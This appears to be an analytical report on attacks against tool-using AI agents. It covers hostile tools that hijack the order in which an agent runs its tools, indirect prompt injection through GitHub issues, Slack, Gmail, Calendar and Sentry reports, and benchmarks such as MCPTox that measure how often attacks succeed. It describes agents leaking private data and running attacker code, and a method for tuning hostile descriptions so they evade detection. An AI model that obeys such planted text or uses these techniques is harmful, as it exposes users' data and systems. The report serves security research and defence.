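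The paper calls an assistant with tools an agent, and defines the agent's *control flow* as the order in which it runs its tools. The model chooses this order for each request, mainly from the tools' descriptions, whereas in most software a programmer sets it in advance. Anyone who writes a tool's description therefore has some influence over the order. *Control-flow hijacking* means getting a hostile tool to run just before or after its target. Unlike in tool shadowing, the hostile tool has to run. It can then collect data from the conversation, which the paper calls *cross-tool harvesting*, or falsify what the target receives or returns, which it calls *cross-tool polluting*.

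The attacker is the hostile tool's developer, and the victims are assistants that other developers have built with LangChain or Llama-Index. Both are software frameworks that come with large collections of ready-made tools, many from outside contributors.

### A falsified YouTube search

LangChain's collection includes a YouTube search tool. Its description specifies a comma-separated list as input, with the search terms first and the maximum number of videos second. The researchers wrote a companion tool that, according to its description, only converts requests into that format.

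| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks for videos about a politician. |
| 2 | The model chooses the YouTube tool and sees that it needs a comma-separated list. |
| 3 | The model calls the companion tool, which offers to write such a list, and gives it the search terms and the number of videos. |
| 4 | The companion forwards them to the attacker's server. |
| 5 | For most searches the server returns a correct list. This search names the politician the attacker is interested in, so the server returns a list asking for videos about a scandal involving him. |
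| 6 | The model passes the list to the YouTube tool, which searches for exactly that. |
| 7 | The model gives the user the scandal videos as the answer to her question. |

The assistant calls the companion because of its description, and the harm comes from the result the companion returns. But that result is only a comma-separated list, as described, and contains no instructions. A developer who tested the companion on other topics would find that it worked, and couldn't read the rule about the politician, which is on the attacker's server.

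The model could write a search term, a comma and a number with little help. The researchers saw the same behaviour with stock tickers, the short codes that identify companies on an exchange. GPT-4o-mini could supply the tickers of public companies and use a financial news tool without help, but it tended to call a ticker converter when one was available. In a conference talk about the paper, Li, Cui and colleagues list this preference for tools over the model's own knowledge as one of the root causes. The preference is generally sensible because a model's knowledge goes out of date.

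### Three kinds of hook

The paper calls whatever links the hostile tool to its target a hook. One kind uses a *logical relation* between two tasks. The financial news tool accepts only tickers, but people usually name the company, so a hostile tool can offer to convert the name. It can do the same for flight searches that need airport codes. Other hooks of this kind have no particular target. A hostile tool can offer to explain error messages, to check a database query for security holes before it runs, or to screen the user's request for attempts to manipulate the model. Developers who worry about attacks might be especially willing to install the last two.

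Another kind uses a *data format*. Only a few tools take the comma-separated list, but many others take web addresses or JSON, a strict notation for structured data in which one wrong quotation mark is an error. The assistant called the researchers' JSON checker before a tool that runs commands on the computer, whether or not the checker contained any code for checking JSON.

The third kind is *wording tuned to what models prefer*. It is for cases where an honest tool already offers the same service and the hostile one has to win the call, so it is closer to squatting than to insertion. The researchers automated the tuning. They had a model choose between each pair of tools in a category, such as web search, and gave each tool *t* a preference score:

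P(*t*) = (number of rivals that the model passed over for *t*) ÷ (number of rivals)

A second model then rewrote the highest-scoring descriptions to stress speed, reliability, fairness or suitability for language models, and the new versions competed in the next round. After several rounds, the researchers offered four models a choice between an existing tool and a rival with a rewritten description. They tested 18 tools with each model, and in 60 of the 72 combinations the rival got more than half of the calls.

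Chance would give half, and some of the results are near that figure because Llama 3.1 tended to pick whichever tool came first in the list. Two search tools, Jina and You, never lost a call to the rival when GPT-4o-mini was choosing. The researchers attributed this to the tools' original descriptions, which already included details that make models more likely to choose a tool, such as "LLM-friendly text" in Jina's. Honest developers were evidently tuning their descriptions too, as Expedia's had in 2023.

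An attacker can also resort to an explicit instruction to call the hostile tool before another tool, and keep that instruction out of the published code. LangChain lets a set of tools load its names and descriptions from a server when the assistant starts, so a reviewer may see only a harmless placeholder. Even a visible instruction might not stand out, because developers of popular legitimate tools also write that the model "must" or should "always" use them.

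### Harvesting and polluting

As with GPT Actions, a hostile tool gets another tool's data only if the model passes it on. An attacker can request the data in the tool's description, in the notes on an input, or just through an input's name. In an example from the talk, a user mentions that her net worth is $3,000 and asks whether to buy Apple shares. The ticker converter doesn't need her net worth, but it has a second input named for it, and the model fills it in.

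A better-disguised tool gives a reason for collecting the data. The researchers wrote a location checker that offers to warn the user if the place she typed doesn't match where she is. The offer is plausible because people do book flights from the wrong city. When the user asked for the nearest airport, the checker also received her physical address if it was anywhere in the context.

A polluting tool can run before or after its target. If the ticker converter runs first, it can answer a question about Apple with the ticker of Applied Digital. The news and price tools then return accurate data about the wrong company. In the talk's example, the assistant receives a share price of $36 instead of $230 and recommends buying. This would be hard to trace from a log, since every tool after the converter worked correctly.

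A hostile tool that runs after the target takes the target's real result and returns an altered one. In the researchers' example, the tool claims to validate financial data but raises share prices by 10%. The correct prices are still in the context, so the model could detect the difference, but it treats the later version as the checked one.

### What Chord counted

To find out how many tools an attacker could target this way, the researchers built an automatic test system called Chord. It used GPT-4o to write the hostile tools and the users' requests, and worked through each target in three stages:

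1. The *hijacker* writes one hostile tool to go before the target and another to go after it. It tries each in five rounds, with a new request and a fresh assistant every time. If fewer than three rounds succeed, it tunes the description and tries again.
2. The *harvester* looks for data that the target handles, adds an input asking for it, and runs five rounds for each item.
3. The *polluter* adds code that falsifies the target's input or output, and runs another five rounds.

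In the first version of their paper, Li, Liao and Cui (2025) put the cost of writing the hostile tools at about one cent per target.

The researchers collected 281 tools and tested the 66 that they could get running without paid accounts or elaborate preparation. The number of targets on which each attack worked was:

| Collection | Tools tested | Hijacking | Harvesting | Polluting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
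| LangChain | 37 | 27 | 27 | 22 |
| Llama-Index | 29 | 23 | 21 | 23 |
| Both | 66 | 50 | 48 | 45 |

The paper gives these totals as 75%, 72% and 68%. Its introduction describes the last two as shares of the tools that Chord could hijack, but the counts show that all three are shares of the 66 tools. Of the 50 tools that Chord could hijack, harvesting worked on 96% and polluting on 90%.

The 2025 version has the same counts. Its subtitle refers to "Multi-Tool Empowered LLM Agents". The version for the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in February 2026 changes this to "Pool-of-Tools" and adds tests on other models and against two more defences.

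A tool counts as vulnerable if an attack worked in even one of five rounds. This low threshold matters little for hijacking, because the median success rate among vulnerable tools was 100% in both collections when the hostile tool went first, and 60% (LangChain) or 80% (Llama-Index) when it went second. Polluting was less reliable, succeeding in at least two of five rounds against half of the vulnerable tools.

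The count may be slightly low. The paper reports 22 Llama-Index tools that Chord could hijack by inserting a tool before them, but the tables on the project's website, *Les Dissonances*, list 27.

Chord generated two companions for the YouTube tool, one to run before the search and one to run after it. According to the website's figures, the first never falsified the search results, although the model called it in every round. The second falsified them every time. The researchers' handmade version shows that the attack in the worked example is possible, but an attacker might have to craft it with some care.

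The 72% for harvesting shows that a hostile tool could usually get the data it asked for, but it doesn't measure how often that data was private. Chord looked for any data connected with the target's work, including medical searches, home addresses and the contents of documents, but also research topics and weather reports. When the target was `sleep`, which makes the assistant wait for a set time, a hostile tool harvested data from its context in every round, presumably the number of seconds. Similarly, a ticker converter that learns a company's name has received only what it needs to do its job.

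The prompts on the website also show that the researchers told GPT-4o to write requests like those of ordinary users, who don't know tickers or airport codes. That is realistic, but it makes the requests more likely to lack the tickers and codes that the hooks are meant to supply. GPT-4o didn't always comply, and many of its requests for the financial news tool contained tickers. The converter's success rate was about 50% across all these requests, compared with almost 100% for those that contained company names.

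Li and colleagues believe that models with stronger reasoning are more vulnerable because they better understand how one tool's output feeds another. A stronger model might also recognize, however, that it doesn't need a tool for something as simple as a comma. They reran the LangChain attacks on two other models. When the hostile tool inserted itself before the other tool, hijacking succeeded in 75% of rounds with GPT-4o, 58% with GPT-OSS-120B and 26% with Llama-4-Scout. But hijacking often failed with Llama-4-Scout because the model called both tools at once or wrote invalid calls, and GPT-4o had written the hostile tools. Three models are also too few to settle the question, and all three are now well behind the best models.

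### Why existing defences missed it

The researchers repeated the attacks on ten of the vulnerable tools, testing four defences in turn. Each cell gives the percentage of rounds in which the attack succeeded, first with the hostile tool placed before its target and then with it placed after.

| Defence | What it does | Hijacking | Harvesting | Polluting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 78 / 73 | 49 / 46 | 18 / 41 |
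| AirGap | Removes data that a call doesn't need | 66 / 74 | 55 / 44 | 11 / 47 |
| Tool filter | Has a model discard tools the request doesn't need | 67 / 57 | 51 / 61 | 13 / 43 |
| Spotlighting | Marks off tool results and tells the model to ignore instructions in them | 60 / 79 | 59 / 40 | 19 / 35 |
| Injection detector | Classifies tool results as safe or as injected instructions | 77 / 76 | 50 / 61 | 20 / 29 |

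None of the defences stopped the attacks, and it's unclear whether any helped a little. Some attacks succeeded more often against a defence than without one, by as much as 16 percentage points. In the 2025 version, Li and colleagues attributed this to randomness in the model. If so, the falls of up to 17 points might be random too. Each hijacking figure is based on at most 50 rounds.

Spotlighting and the detector failed because both look for instructions in a tool's results, and these results contain none. More rounds would not change that. A list of search terms or a share price is ordinary data, whether it's true or false. The detector flagged a few results from a hostile tool that returned search patterns, but only because the patterns were full of unusual punctuation.

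AirGap had a similar difficulty, since a location does seem relevant to a location checker. The researchers considered the tool filter the most effective of the four, but it sometimes removed the legitimate tool as well. In one case, it removed a web search tool from a request about share prices. The researchers could also bypass the filter by stating in the malicious tool's description that the tool was necessary.

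Scanning the descriptions instead of the results is difficult because honest tools also refer to each other. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) points out that a description can influence another tool's use without naming it, and that many explicit references are harmless. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) reports a test in which a scanner wrongly flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions from public MCP servers, six of them because they mentioned a related tool, for example to recommend it for another job. Such a scanner might catch the YouTube companion, which names its target, but would have less evidence against the JSON checker, which names no other tool.

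Li and colleagues also attacked two systems that change how the assistant plans its work. One was IsolateGPT, formerly called SecGPT, which Iqbal and colleagues developed from their proposal to sandbox plugins. It keeps tools apart while they run, but a planning model still reads all their descriptions. The test request was for fares from two taxi services, and the hostile tool was described as adding tax and tips to one service's fare. The planner placed the hostile tool directly after that service in all ten rounds.

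IsolateGPT would still ask the user before passing the fare along. But the researchers expect people to tire of such questions, and a tool that calculates tips has an obvious reason to see the fare. They make a related argument about CaMeL, though they did not test it. CaMeL plans with one model and reads untrusted results with another, much as Willison had suggested, but its planner also reads the tool descriptions.

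The other system was ACE, which plans from the user's request before looking at the available tools, then matches each step to the tool with the most similar description. The researchers attacked it with a fare lookup tool whose description was closer to the planned step than the real taxi service's, and ACE chose the fare tool every time. This experiment shows squatting, not a tool adding an extra step to ACE's plan. Adding a step should be harder because the plan exists before any description can affect it.

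Because a hostile tool that looks helpful is hard to identify, Li and colleagues suggest monitoring what data leaves the assistant and what actions the assistant takes. *A2M* (2026) offers some support for this, though it tested different attacks. In its test, the assistant labelled third-party tools' results as untrusted and local data as confidential, and applied rules based on those labels before each call. The model still called the hostile tool more than 80% of the time, but three types of attack reached their goal in only 11% to 23% of runs. Rules like these could keep a ticker converter from receiving a user's net worth, but they would not detect that it had returned the wrong ticker.

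### The tool that is already installed

All of these experiments assume that the assistant already has access to the hostile tool. Li and colleagues defend this assumption mainly by pointing to how developers choose tools. LangChain's documentation recommends importing whole sets of tools, so developers may not look at each one. Outside contributors write many of the tools, and the frameworks' review guidelines are not specific to security. Independent auditors have found dozens of exploitable flaws in tools from these collections, which suggests that review misses some flaws.

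Those flaws were mistakes in legitimate tools, however, and the researchers did not try to get a malicious one accepted. An attacker would have to contribute to a popular set of tools, take one over or persuade people to install a new one. Developers might well want some of the example tools on their own, such as a ticker converter or a check for database attacks, but few would look for one that writes comma-separated lists.

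Like a malicious MCP server, a malicious LangChain tool could steal files itself, without exploiting another tool, because it runs as code in the developer's own program. But a reviewer could find the code that steals the files. The YouTube companion is harder to spot because it sends its input to a server and returns the answer, as many legitimate tools do.

Given this assumption, the 75% measures the share of tools for which Chord could write a hostile companion. It doesn't measure how many hostile tools exist, or imply that three-quarters of the tools have a bug. A target's developer could remove some hooks, for instance by letting the YouTube tool accept the search terms and the number separately, or the news tool accept company names. But the developer has no obvious way to stop another tool from offering to check the target's results.

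Li and colleagues reported the attacks to LangChain and Llama-Index and promised to post the responses on the project's website, but it doesn't show any. They argue that MCP servers are open to the same attacks, because models also choose MCP tools by their descriptions and anyone can publish a server. Chord tested only the two frameworks' own tools, so this is still a prediction, though probably a correct one.

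## Trusted connectors turned against each other by outside text

An outsider can attack through trusted tools if he can write something the assistant will later read. His text enters the context in a tool result or a file, and none of the tools is malicious. Rehberger showed this with WebPilot and Zapier in 2023, and Invariant Labs did so with a WhatsApp message in April 2025. Between May 2025 and August 2026, security companies described similar attacks through GitHub, Slack, Google Drive, Gmail, Google Calendar and Sentry, a service that collects error reports from software.

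### A public issue that exposed private repositories

Anyone on GitHub can open an issue on a public repository. GitHub's official MCP server lets an assistant read those issues and, with the same token, read the user's private repositories and propose changes to public ones. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) shows how an attacker can use an issue to misuse the assistant's access to both kinds of repository.

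The researchers set up an account with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private repositories containing personal information. They then opened an issue on the public repository, praising the game, complaining that its author was not well known, and asking for a chapter about the author that drew on all the author's repositories. When the user asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues, Claude read the private repositories and copied information from them into a pull request on the public one. Anyone could then read the user's salary, a plan to move to South America and the names of private projects.

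A user who read Claude Desktop's confirmation requests might well have wondered why reviewing a game's issues required access to her private repositories. But Invariant Labs points out that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking the requests.

The researchers say the server's code is not at fault and GitHub alone can't fix the problem. That seems right, since the server returned issues the user had asked for, and opening pull requests is one of its main purposes. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* also says there is no obvious fix. Invariant Labs recommends limiting the assistant to one repository per session, a rule that its own security product can enforce and that would have stopped this attack. The company says the rule keeps the assistant fully functional, but a developer who changes a library and then the program that uses it needs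 both repositories. The rule also covers only GitHub's tools, so text from a private repository could still leave through another server.

Running each server in its own sandbox wouldn't have helped, because one server gave access to the attacker's text, the private data and a place to publish that data. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison calls this combination the *lethal trifecta*: access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out. In most of the later cases, the three parts come from different products.

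### Slack's link previews as a way out

On 27 May 2025, the day after Invariant Labs published its post, Rehberger told Anthropic about a less obvious way to leak data through the Slack MCP server, which Anthropic had released as an example when it introduced the protocol. A user can restrict this server to posting in one private channel, and might then let the assistant post without asking because no outsider can read the channel. But when a message contains a link, Slack fetches the linked page to show a preview. If the link points to an attacker's server and ends in a secret, fetching the page sends the secret to the attacker.

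Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* describes two tests. In one, the user had Claude Desktop summarise a document and post the summary for her team. The document contained instructions to copy the latest message from another Slack channel into a link to Rehberger's server and post the link in a private channel. In the other, Claude Code analysed a source file containing invisible instructions, read an API key unrelated to Slack from a settings file on the developer's computer, and posted the key to Slack inside a link.

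Rehberger adds that data from other MCP servers could leak the same way. Neither test covers this, but he is probably right, because the model can write anything in the shared context into an address.

A user who confirmed every message could still miss the attack, because the message goes to the channel she expects. Her colleagues might notice the strange link, but Slack will already have fetched it.

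Unlike the GitHub server, this one had a simple fix. A developer could add two settings to stop Slack from previewing links and media in the assistant's messages, and this worked when Rehberger tried it. Anthropic never added the settings. It archived the server on 29 May with no plan to fix its security flaws, and Rehberger couldn't tell whether his report had prompted that. The server still had more than 14,000 downloads a week when he wrote his advisory, but automated systems can download the same package many times, so it's unclear how many people were using it.

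### ChatGPT's connectors and memory

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes a 2025 attack that uses an uploaded document to reach the user's Google Drive. The document contains instructions in tiny white text, which ChatGPT reads when the user asks for a summary. The hidden text says that her request was a mistake and that she is a developer with a deadline who urgently needs the API keys in her Drive. It then instructs ChatGPT to put the keys in the address of an image.

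Rehberger had reported the same image leak in 2023. OpenAI had since begun checking each address before ChatGPT loaded an image from it, and the check blocked the researchers' first attempt. They moved the image to Azure Blob Storage, Microsoft's file storage service. ChatGPT accepted the address, and the storage service recorded the full request, including the keys, in a log the researchers could read. The check apparently allowed Microsoft's domain, although customers control what is stored there and can see who requests it. OpenAI was among the vendors that issued patches after Zenity disclosed its attacks.

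Zenity calls this a zero-click attack because the user doesn't have to click a link, but in Zenity's description she has to upload the document. The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* describes an easier version in which sharing the document with her is enough.

The security company Radware sent the instructions in an email, so no upload was needed. ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025) summarises Radware's first attack, in which ChatGPT's Deep Research feature read the email and leaked data from the same Gmail account. OpenAI received a report of the flaw on 18 June 2025 and patched it in early August.

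Radware's *ZombieAgent* covers the follow-up, which leaked data one character at a time through prewritten web addresses. It also shows how an attacker could combine a connector with ChatGPT's *memory*, the information it keeps about a user between chats. OpenAI had tried to keep the two apart. Once ChatGPT had used a connector in a chat, it could not use memory there, and it would not open an attacker's address stored in memory. But it could still read memory first and use a connector afterwards. The attack used that order:

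1. The user shares a file with ChatGPT, and instructions in the file make ChatGPT save two rules in its memory.
2. One rule tells ChatGPT to save any sensitive information that the user mentions. The other tells it to read an email from the attacker, identified by its subject line, whenever she sends a message.
3. In a later chat, ChatGPT reads the rules, opens the email through the Gmail connector and follows the instructions there.
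4. ChatGPT leaks the data through the addresses in the email, and only then answers the user.

The stored rule only pointed to the email containing the attacker's addresses, so the addresses themselves never had to be in memory. Neither of OpenAI's restrictions covered this method. The user had to share the file only once, and the attacker could presumably change the instructions later by sending another email with the same subject.

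Radware demonstrated its attacks mainly with Gmail, but argues that any service ChatGPT can read through a connector could deliver the instructions or supply the data. Five connected services create 20 routes from one service to another. Radware did not test most of these routes, and some may be harder to exploit. OpenAI fixed the flaws on 16 December 2025, nearly three months after Radware reported them. According to Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from opening links from emails, with some exceptions.

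An attack disclosed in July 2026 is a borderline case because it began with a link that the user clicked. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) describes the flaw in ChatGPT's Workspace Agents, which OpenAI has since fixed. The link made ChatGPT create a new agent in the employee's account with its approvals switched off. The agent could use the apps the employee had already connected. According to The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*, it checked an inbox for the attacker's orders every five minutes. Salt Labs could similarly install a plugin with a link in 2023. Once the new agent was running, the attacker needed only email to direct its use of the other apps.

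### A calendar event that ran code

Claude Desktop Extensions add tools that run on the user's computer. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* shows how a Google Calendar event could trigger one of these tools. The user asked Claude to deal with her calendar, using the words "take care of it". Claude read an attacker's event and ran the attacker's code through an extension that could execute commands. The extensions had the user's full permissions and no sandbox.

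Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* dates the report to 9 February 2026 and gives the flaw's severity as 10 out of 10. LayerX estimated that the flaw affected 50 extensions with more than 10,000 active users. These users were potentially at risk, but nobody in these accounts claims that an attacker had used the flaw.

Because the request was vague, Claude may have treated the attacker's text as part of the task. A user who tells an assistant to take care of her calendar has arguably asked it to act on the text in its events. The Decoder's *AI agents face an uncomfortable truth* reports that Anthropic had no plans to fix the flaw. According to PointGuard AI, the company's reason was that users decide which permissions to grant.

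The user installed one tool to read her calendar and another to automate her computer, but she may not have realised that together they let a stranger run commands on her computer through a calendar event. A warning when she installed the second tool would have been useful, even if Anthropic was right that the choice was hers.

Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Anthropic Claude Extensions Can Lead to RCE in Google Calendar* mentions a related flaw in Google's Gemini assistant, which the security company Miggo had reported a month earlier. The flaw let an attacker use a Google Calendar invitation to access and leak private data.

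### A fake error report that ran code

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes a similar path from Sentry to a developer's terminal. A website sends its errors to Sentry with a key called a DSN. The key is visible in the site's code because visitors' browsers need it to report errors. It doesn't let anyone read reports, but anyone can copy it and send a false one.

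Tenet's researchers wrote an error report with a "Resolution" section that was formatted like Sentry's own advice and contained a command to download and run a program. When a developer asked a coding agent to fix the unresolved errors, Sentry's MCP server returned the report and the agent ran the command with the developer's permissions. According to HEAL Security's *New Agentjacking Attack Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent to Run Code*, Tenet's program checked for credentials, measured the sizes of certain configuration files, and sent Tenet a summary. A real attacker's program could have stolen the credentials.

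Press reports of the attack repeat three figures, which measure different things:

| Figure | What it counts | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| 2,388 organisations | Organisations with a DSN that would accept a false report | How many let an AI agent read their Sentry errors |
| More than 100 agents | Agents that acted on Tenet's false reports | How many reports Tenet sent, and how many agents belonged to the same organisation |
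| 85% | Success rate across popular coding agents | How many attempts Tenet made, and how the agents differed |

Tenet's report opens with the first two figures. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* also attributes the 85% to Tenet and names Claude Code, Cursor and Codex among the agents. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* says the rate comes from controlled tests. Neither article gives the number of attempts.

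The figure of 2,388 organisations is less alarming than it sounds, because a DSN is public by design. It mostly shows how many organisations use Sentry in the normal way and were easy for Tenet to find. It also doesn't mean the attack would work on 85% of them, because an organisation whose agents never read Sentry is not at risk.

The 100 agents are better evidence because they included agents at real companies, one of them worth about $250 billion, so the attack worked on systems that Tenet had not set up itself. Hackread's *Agentjacking* says the agents belonged to more than 100 organisations, while Tenet's own summary counts agents. In what Tenet calls "controlled testing", it mainly controlled the program that the agents ran.

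The researchers also told agents to treat tool output as untrusted, but the agents still ran the program. In TechSpective (2026), Barak Sternberg of Tenet says he thinks an agent investigating an error sees the command as its own conclusion, so it doesn't apply the warning about outside data. This is a guess about how the models reason, but it fits the design of the attack. Running a diagnostic program is a normal way to investigate an error, so it seems less odd than reading private repositories to review a game's issues. A developer who saw the command in a confirmation dialog might approve it for the same reason.

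Tenet told Sentry about the attack on 3 June 2026, six days before the date of its report. Sentry added a filter for a piece of text from Tenet's demonstration, but called the general problem "technically not defensible" and left the rest to model makers. Its position has some merit, because Sentry must accept error reports from strangers' browsers and can't tell which errors really happened. It could perhaps display submitted text in a way that nobody could mistake for Sentry's own advice, although the agent would still read the command.

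Tenet later extended the idea to other companies' logs. Cloudflare and Datadog, which many businesses use to run and monitor their websites, also accept reports sent with a public key, according to TechSpective. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* describes how hijacked agents could redirect a company's email and web traffic around its firewall. Tenet says half of the Fortune 500 are vulnerable. If that estimate is like the count of DSNs, it mainly reflects which products these companies use rather than how many attacks would succeed.

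### Why vetting developers doesn't stop these attacks

A reviewer could have approved almost every tool in these cases, because the developers were honest and the attackers wrote their texts later. To prevent the attacks, the reviewer would have had to reject any tool that returns text written by strangers, including mail, calendars, issue trackers and shared documents, which are among the main reasons to connect an assistant to other services.

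A reviewer can still find a weakness within one tool, such as the link previews in the Slack server, but doesn't know which other tools the user will add. The danger in the Sentry case came from combining its MCP server with a terminal. The server only had to return an error report, and the command ran in the terminal, which the developer had given the agent for other work.

The same is true of the parts of the lethal trifecta:

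| Case | Outsider's text | Private data | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | An issue on a public repository | Private repositories | A pull request on the public repository |
| Slack and Claude Code | A source file | An API key on the developer's computer | Slack's link preview |
| ChatGPT and Google Drive | An uploaded document | API keys in the user's Drive | An image's address |
| ChatGPT's memory and Gmail | A shared file, then an email | The user's conversations | Prewritten web addresses |
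| Sentry | A false error report | Credentials on the developer's computer | The downloaded program |

The theft works only if the assistant has access to private data, reads outside text, and has a way to send data out. A stranger can't give it instructions if it reads no outside text, and without a way out, any data it collects stays in the user's conversation. A read-only mail connector provides the first two conditions. If the user then adds a tool that opens web pages, which can provide the third, a stranger may be able to steal the user's mail by sending an email, even though neither tool has changed.

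An agent's decisions can also combine to cause harm even when each one is harmless alone. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) reports on tests by Elad Meged of Novee Security of coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that read proposed changes to public repositories without a person checking each step. In the pattern he describes, an agent approves a command because it looks safe, then posts the output publicly because that is the default. Anthropic's agent leaked secrets this way. The company patched each route he reported and paid him for it, but he could tell from each patch where to look for the next one. His last route sent nothing to an attacker's server, so a check on outgoing connections would have missed it.

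Sternberg compares the situation to the early years of cloud computing, before customers and providers had agreed on who was responsible for what. Sentry can't see what an agent does with an error report, and Anthropic doesn't know enough about a customer's business to judge every command. Still, the assistant's maker is better placed than a tool's developer to detect an attack, because its application handles the calls to all the tools. The application can detect when an agent that has read a stranger's text is about to send private data somewhere, even if it can't always determine whether the user wanted that.

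The lethal trifecta describes data theft. To cause other damage, an attacker needs only outside text and a tool that can change something, so blocking every way to send data out would not prevent these attacks. For example, Radware also got ChatGPT to change the medical history in its memory of a user, which led it to give her harmful advice. A calendar event that can run commands could delete a user's files.

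## How often the attacks succeed, and whether they occur in practice

Demonstrations show that one tool's text can misdirect another tool. To measure how often such attacks succeed, researchers have run fixed sets of them against many models. Most of these tests use hostile MCP servers, and the results vary greatly.

### Hostile descriptions beside real tools

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, took 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers and wrote hostile tool descriptions to go alongside them, with help from GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5. The hostile tool never has to run, because a legitimate tool on the trusted server does the damage. The cases follow three patterns:

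| What the hostile description does | Example | Cases | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers a service, but sends the model to another tool first | The user asks for the time, and the model reads a private key | 224 | 36.7% |
| Adds a step to a job that doesn't involve the hostile tool | The user asks for a new file, and the model reads a private key first | 548 | 26.7% |
| Changes a detail in a call to another tool | The user's email goes to the attacker's address | 725 | 46.7% |

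These add up to 1,497 cases, although the paper's abstract gives 1,348. The third pattern is Invariant Labs' email attack. Wang and colleagues suggest that it works best because the model still calls the tool the user wanted, with only one value changed.

For each case, the researchers put the trusted server's tools and the hostile description in the model's instructions, gave the model a user's request and recorded the tool call it wrote. They counted an attack as successful if the model called a legitimate tool to carry out the instructions in the hostile description. In the private key examples, success meant that the model tried to read the key. The attacker would still need a way to retrieve the key.

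Wang and colleagues tested some models both with and without reasoning, in which the model works through a problem before answering, for a total of 20 settings. The average success rate was 36.5%, ranging from 5.1% for Qwen3-14b without reasoning to 72.8% for o1-mini. Models very rarely refused, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in under 3% of cases. In 18.9% of the failed attacks, the model called the hostile tool itself. The researchers count this as a failure because it isn't stealthy, but many attackers would still benefit from the call.

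Small changes in wording could greatly affect how often an attack succeeded. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed the third pattern in 47.7% of cases, but in only 6.4% when a tag marked the hostile text as important. But on average across all the models, the tag slightly increased the success rate.

The researchers conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable. Turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate for Qwen3-8b from 14.0% to 41.8%, and the other Qwen3 models showed similar increases. The evidence that larger models are more vulnerable is weaker. With reasoning on, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 was less vulnerable than the 8-billion one, and the 235-billion one was less vulnerable than the 32-billion one.

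### Descriptions that improve by trial and error

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-ITP*, automated the writing of hostile descriptions. Their system works on the second pattern:

1. The attacker picks an ordinary tool on a trusted server and a more powerful one on the same server, such as a tool that writes files.
2. One model writes five candidate descriptions for a hostile tool. They present the powerful tool as a compliance step that must come before the ordinary one.
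3. A second model reads each candidate along with the trusted tools and responds to sample requests. A candidate scores one point whenever this model calls the powerful tool, and half a point if it calls the hostile tool instead.
4. A third model judges whether the candidate looks malicious. If so, the candidate loses points.
5. The first model receives the best candidate with notes on what went wrong, and tries again.

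The attacker needs only the trusted server's public list of tools, and doesn't have to see the user's requests or the inside of the user's model.

Li and colleagues tested the method on the 548 second-pattern cases from MCPTox, using nine models in 12 settings. The headline success rate of 84.2% is for GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model. The lowest rate was 7.4%, for Qwen3-8b without reasoning. The 12 rates average about 53%, compared with about 37% for the original MCPTox descriptions in the same settings. Success rates rose a lot for some models, but by less than two percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

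Li and colleagues report that the original descriptions already succeeded against GPT-3.5-turbo in 48.2% of cases, whereas Wang and colleagues had reported 1.2% for the same pattern and model. The two papers agree to within about 11 percentage points in the other 11 settings, so GPT-3.5-turbo's output, or the way the researchers handled it, probably differed between the studies. The improvement from 48.2% to 84.2%, which produced the headline result, is therefore hard to interpret.

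Detection rates also vary with the method and the model. Tencent's scanner, AI-Infra-Guard, flagged 0.3% of the new descriptions with Qwen3-14b as its model and 1.0% with o1-mini. A second detection method flagged 22.0% and 31.4% with the same two models. Li and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models detect more of their descriptions.

### Tests that run the tools

MCPTox scores the call that a model writes. MCP Security Bench, by Zhang and colleagues, runs the servers and then checks the assistant's workspace, for example to see whether a file has changed. It has 2,000 attack cases built from 65 user tasks. The assistant also has two trusted servers, one for files and one for controlling the computer, and an attack can misuse their tools. Averages across ten models for the attacks that bear most on other tools were:

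| Attack | Average success | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in a hostile tool's description | 20.2% | 0% (Llama 3.3 70B) | 66.9% (Claude 4 Sonnet) |
| Tool result that impersonates the user | 45.7% | 0.3% (GPT-5) | 91.8% (GPT-4o-mini) |
| Tool result with a false error message | 39.2% | 1.3% (GPT-5) | 85.3% (DeepSeek-V3.1) |
| Near-copy of a trusted tool's name, then a false error | 14.6% | 0% (GPT-5) | 35.0% (Qwen3 8B) |
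| Tool that sends the model to a second hostile tool, which asks for extra data | 53.8% | 8.8% (Qwen3 30B) | 93.8% (GPT-4o-mini) |

The last row partly reflects requests for extra data, which were the most successful single attack in the benchmark, at 76.5%. But in the paper's example, the extra input asks for the name of the language model. An assistant might well give that to a stranger's tool and still withhold the user's email.

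The table is also relevant to Invariant Labs' suggestion that models trust tool descriptions more than tool results. GPT-5 followed the instruction in the description in 48.9% of cases, but almost never followed one in a hostile tool's result. This would fit training a model to distrust tool results. GPT-4o-mini showed the opposite pattern, following descriptions in only 2.6% of cases. The comparison is imperfect because the hostile results included a pretext for the instruction, while the descriptions stated it bluntly. Still, it suggests that a model can remain vulnerable to one type of attack after its developer has nearly eliminated the other.

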